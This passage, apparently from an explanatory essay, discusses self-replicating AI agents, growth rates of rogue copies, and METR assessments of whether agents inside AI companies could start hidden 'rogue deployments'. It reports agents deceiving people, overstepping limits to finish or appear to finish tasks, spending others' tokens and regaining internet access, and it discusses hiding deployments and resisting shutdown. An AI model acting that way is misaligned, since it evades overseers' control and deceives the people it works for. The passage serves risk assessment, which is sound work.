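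An agent may also replace the model it runs on. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a program that spreads by copying a character's instructions can change those instructions at will and switch to another model almost as easily. The new model may follow the instructions differently or refuse them.

In the growth model, only copies that keep the original aim add to the power behind it. If half of the new copies keep it, the group with that aim gains 1 per cent a day instead of 2. It also loses 1 per cent a day, so it stops growing. If 90 per cent of new copies keep the aim, the group still doubles every 87 days at the same loss rate.

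Copies whose aims have changed can still do harm. They use stolen machines or compete for money, and those that put the most resources into copying themselves will tend to outnumber the rest, whatever the first copy's aim was. But copies with different aims may compete for resources or expose one another, so they are less likely to act together as one powerful agent.

### Small deployments inside AI companies

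An agent that runs inside an AI company already meets some of these conditions. The company pays for the processors, so the agent doesn't have to earn a surplus or pass a seller's identity check. The outcome depends mostly on how soon people notice the extra copies and whether they can remove them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

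METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about what "robust" means. The agents could not have hidden a significant rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves, the skills that would keep losses low.

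This supports the claim that limited systems are safe, as long as someone is looking for problems. People investigate only once they suspect something, and OpenAI took 91 days to discover that a model had spent a stranger's test tokens. A hidden deployment that doubled every week would grow from one copy to about 8,000 in those 13 weeks, though people would probably notice the missing computing power much earlier.

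Growth also requires agents that keep reinvesting what they gain. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes what it needs for one task and then stops doesn't start a growing group, even if it could.

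METR calls the exercise a pilot. The companies had some influence over what it could publish. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and participants could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered not solidly defensible or particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published report.

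The conclusions describe agents as they were in February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove in the following months. OpenAI's agents did get back onto the internet in July after staff had repaired the server they used, but only because OpenAI had restarted the tests. The episode therefore doesn't show that agents could have resisted a determined shutdown.

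METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment of all four companies in late 2026, and two reports on Anthropic do not replace a new assessment. METR's November report is about the speed of AI research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's own account of the danger from its models, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal report.
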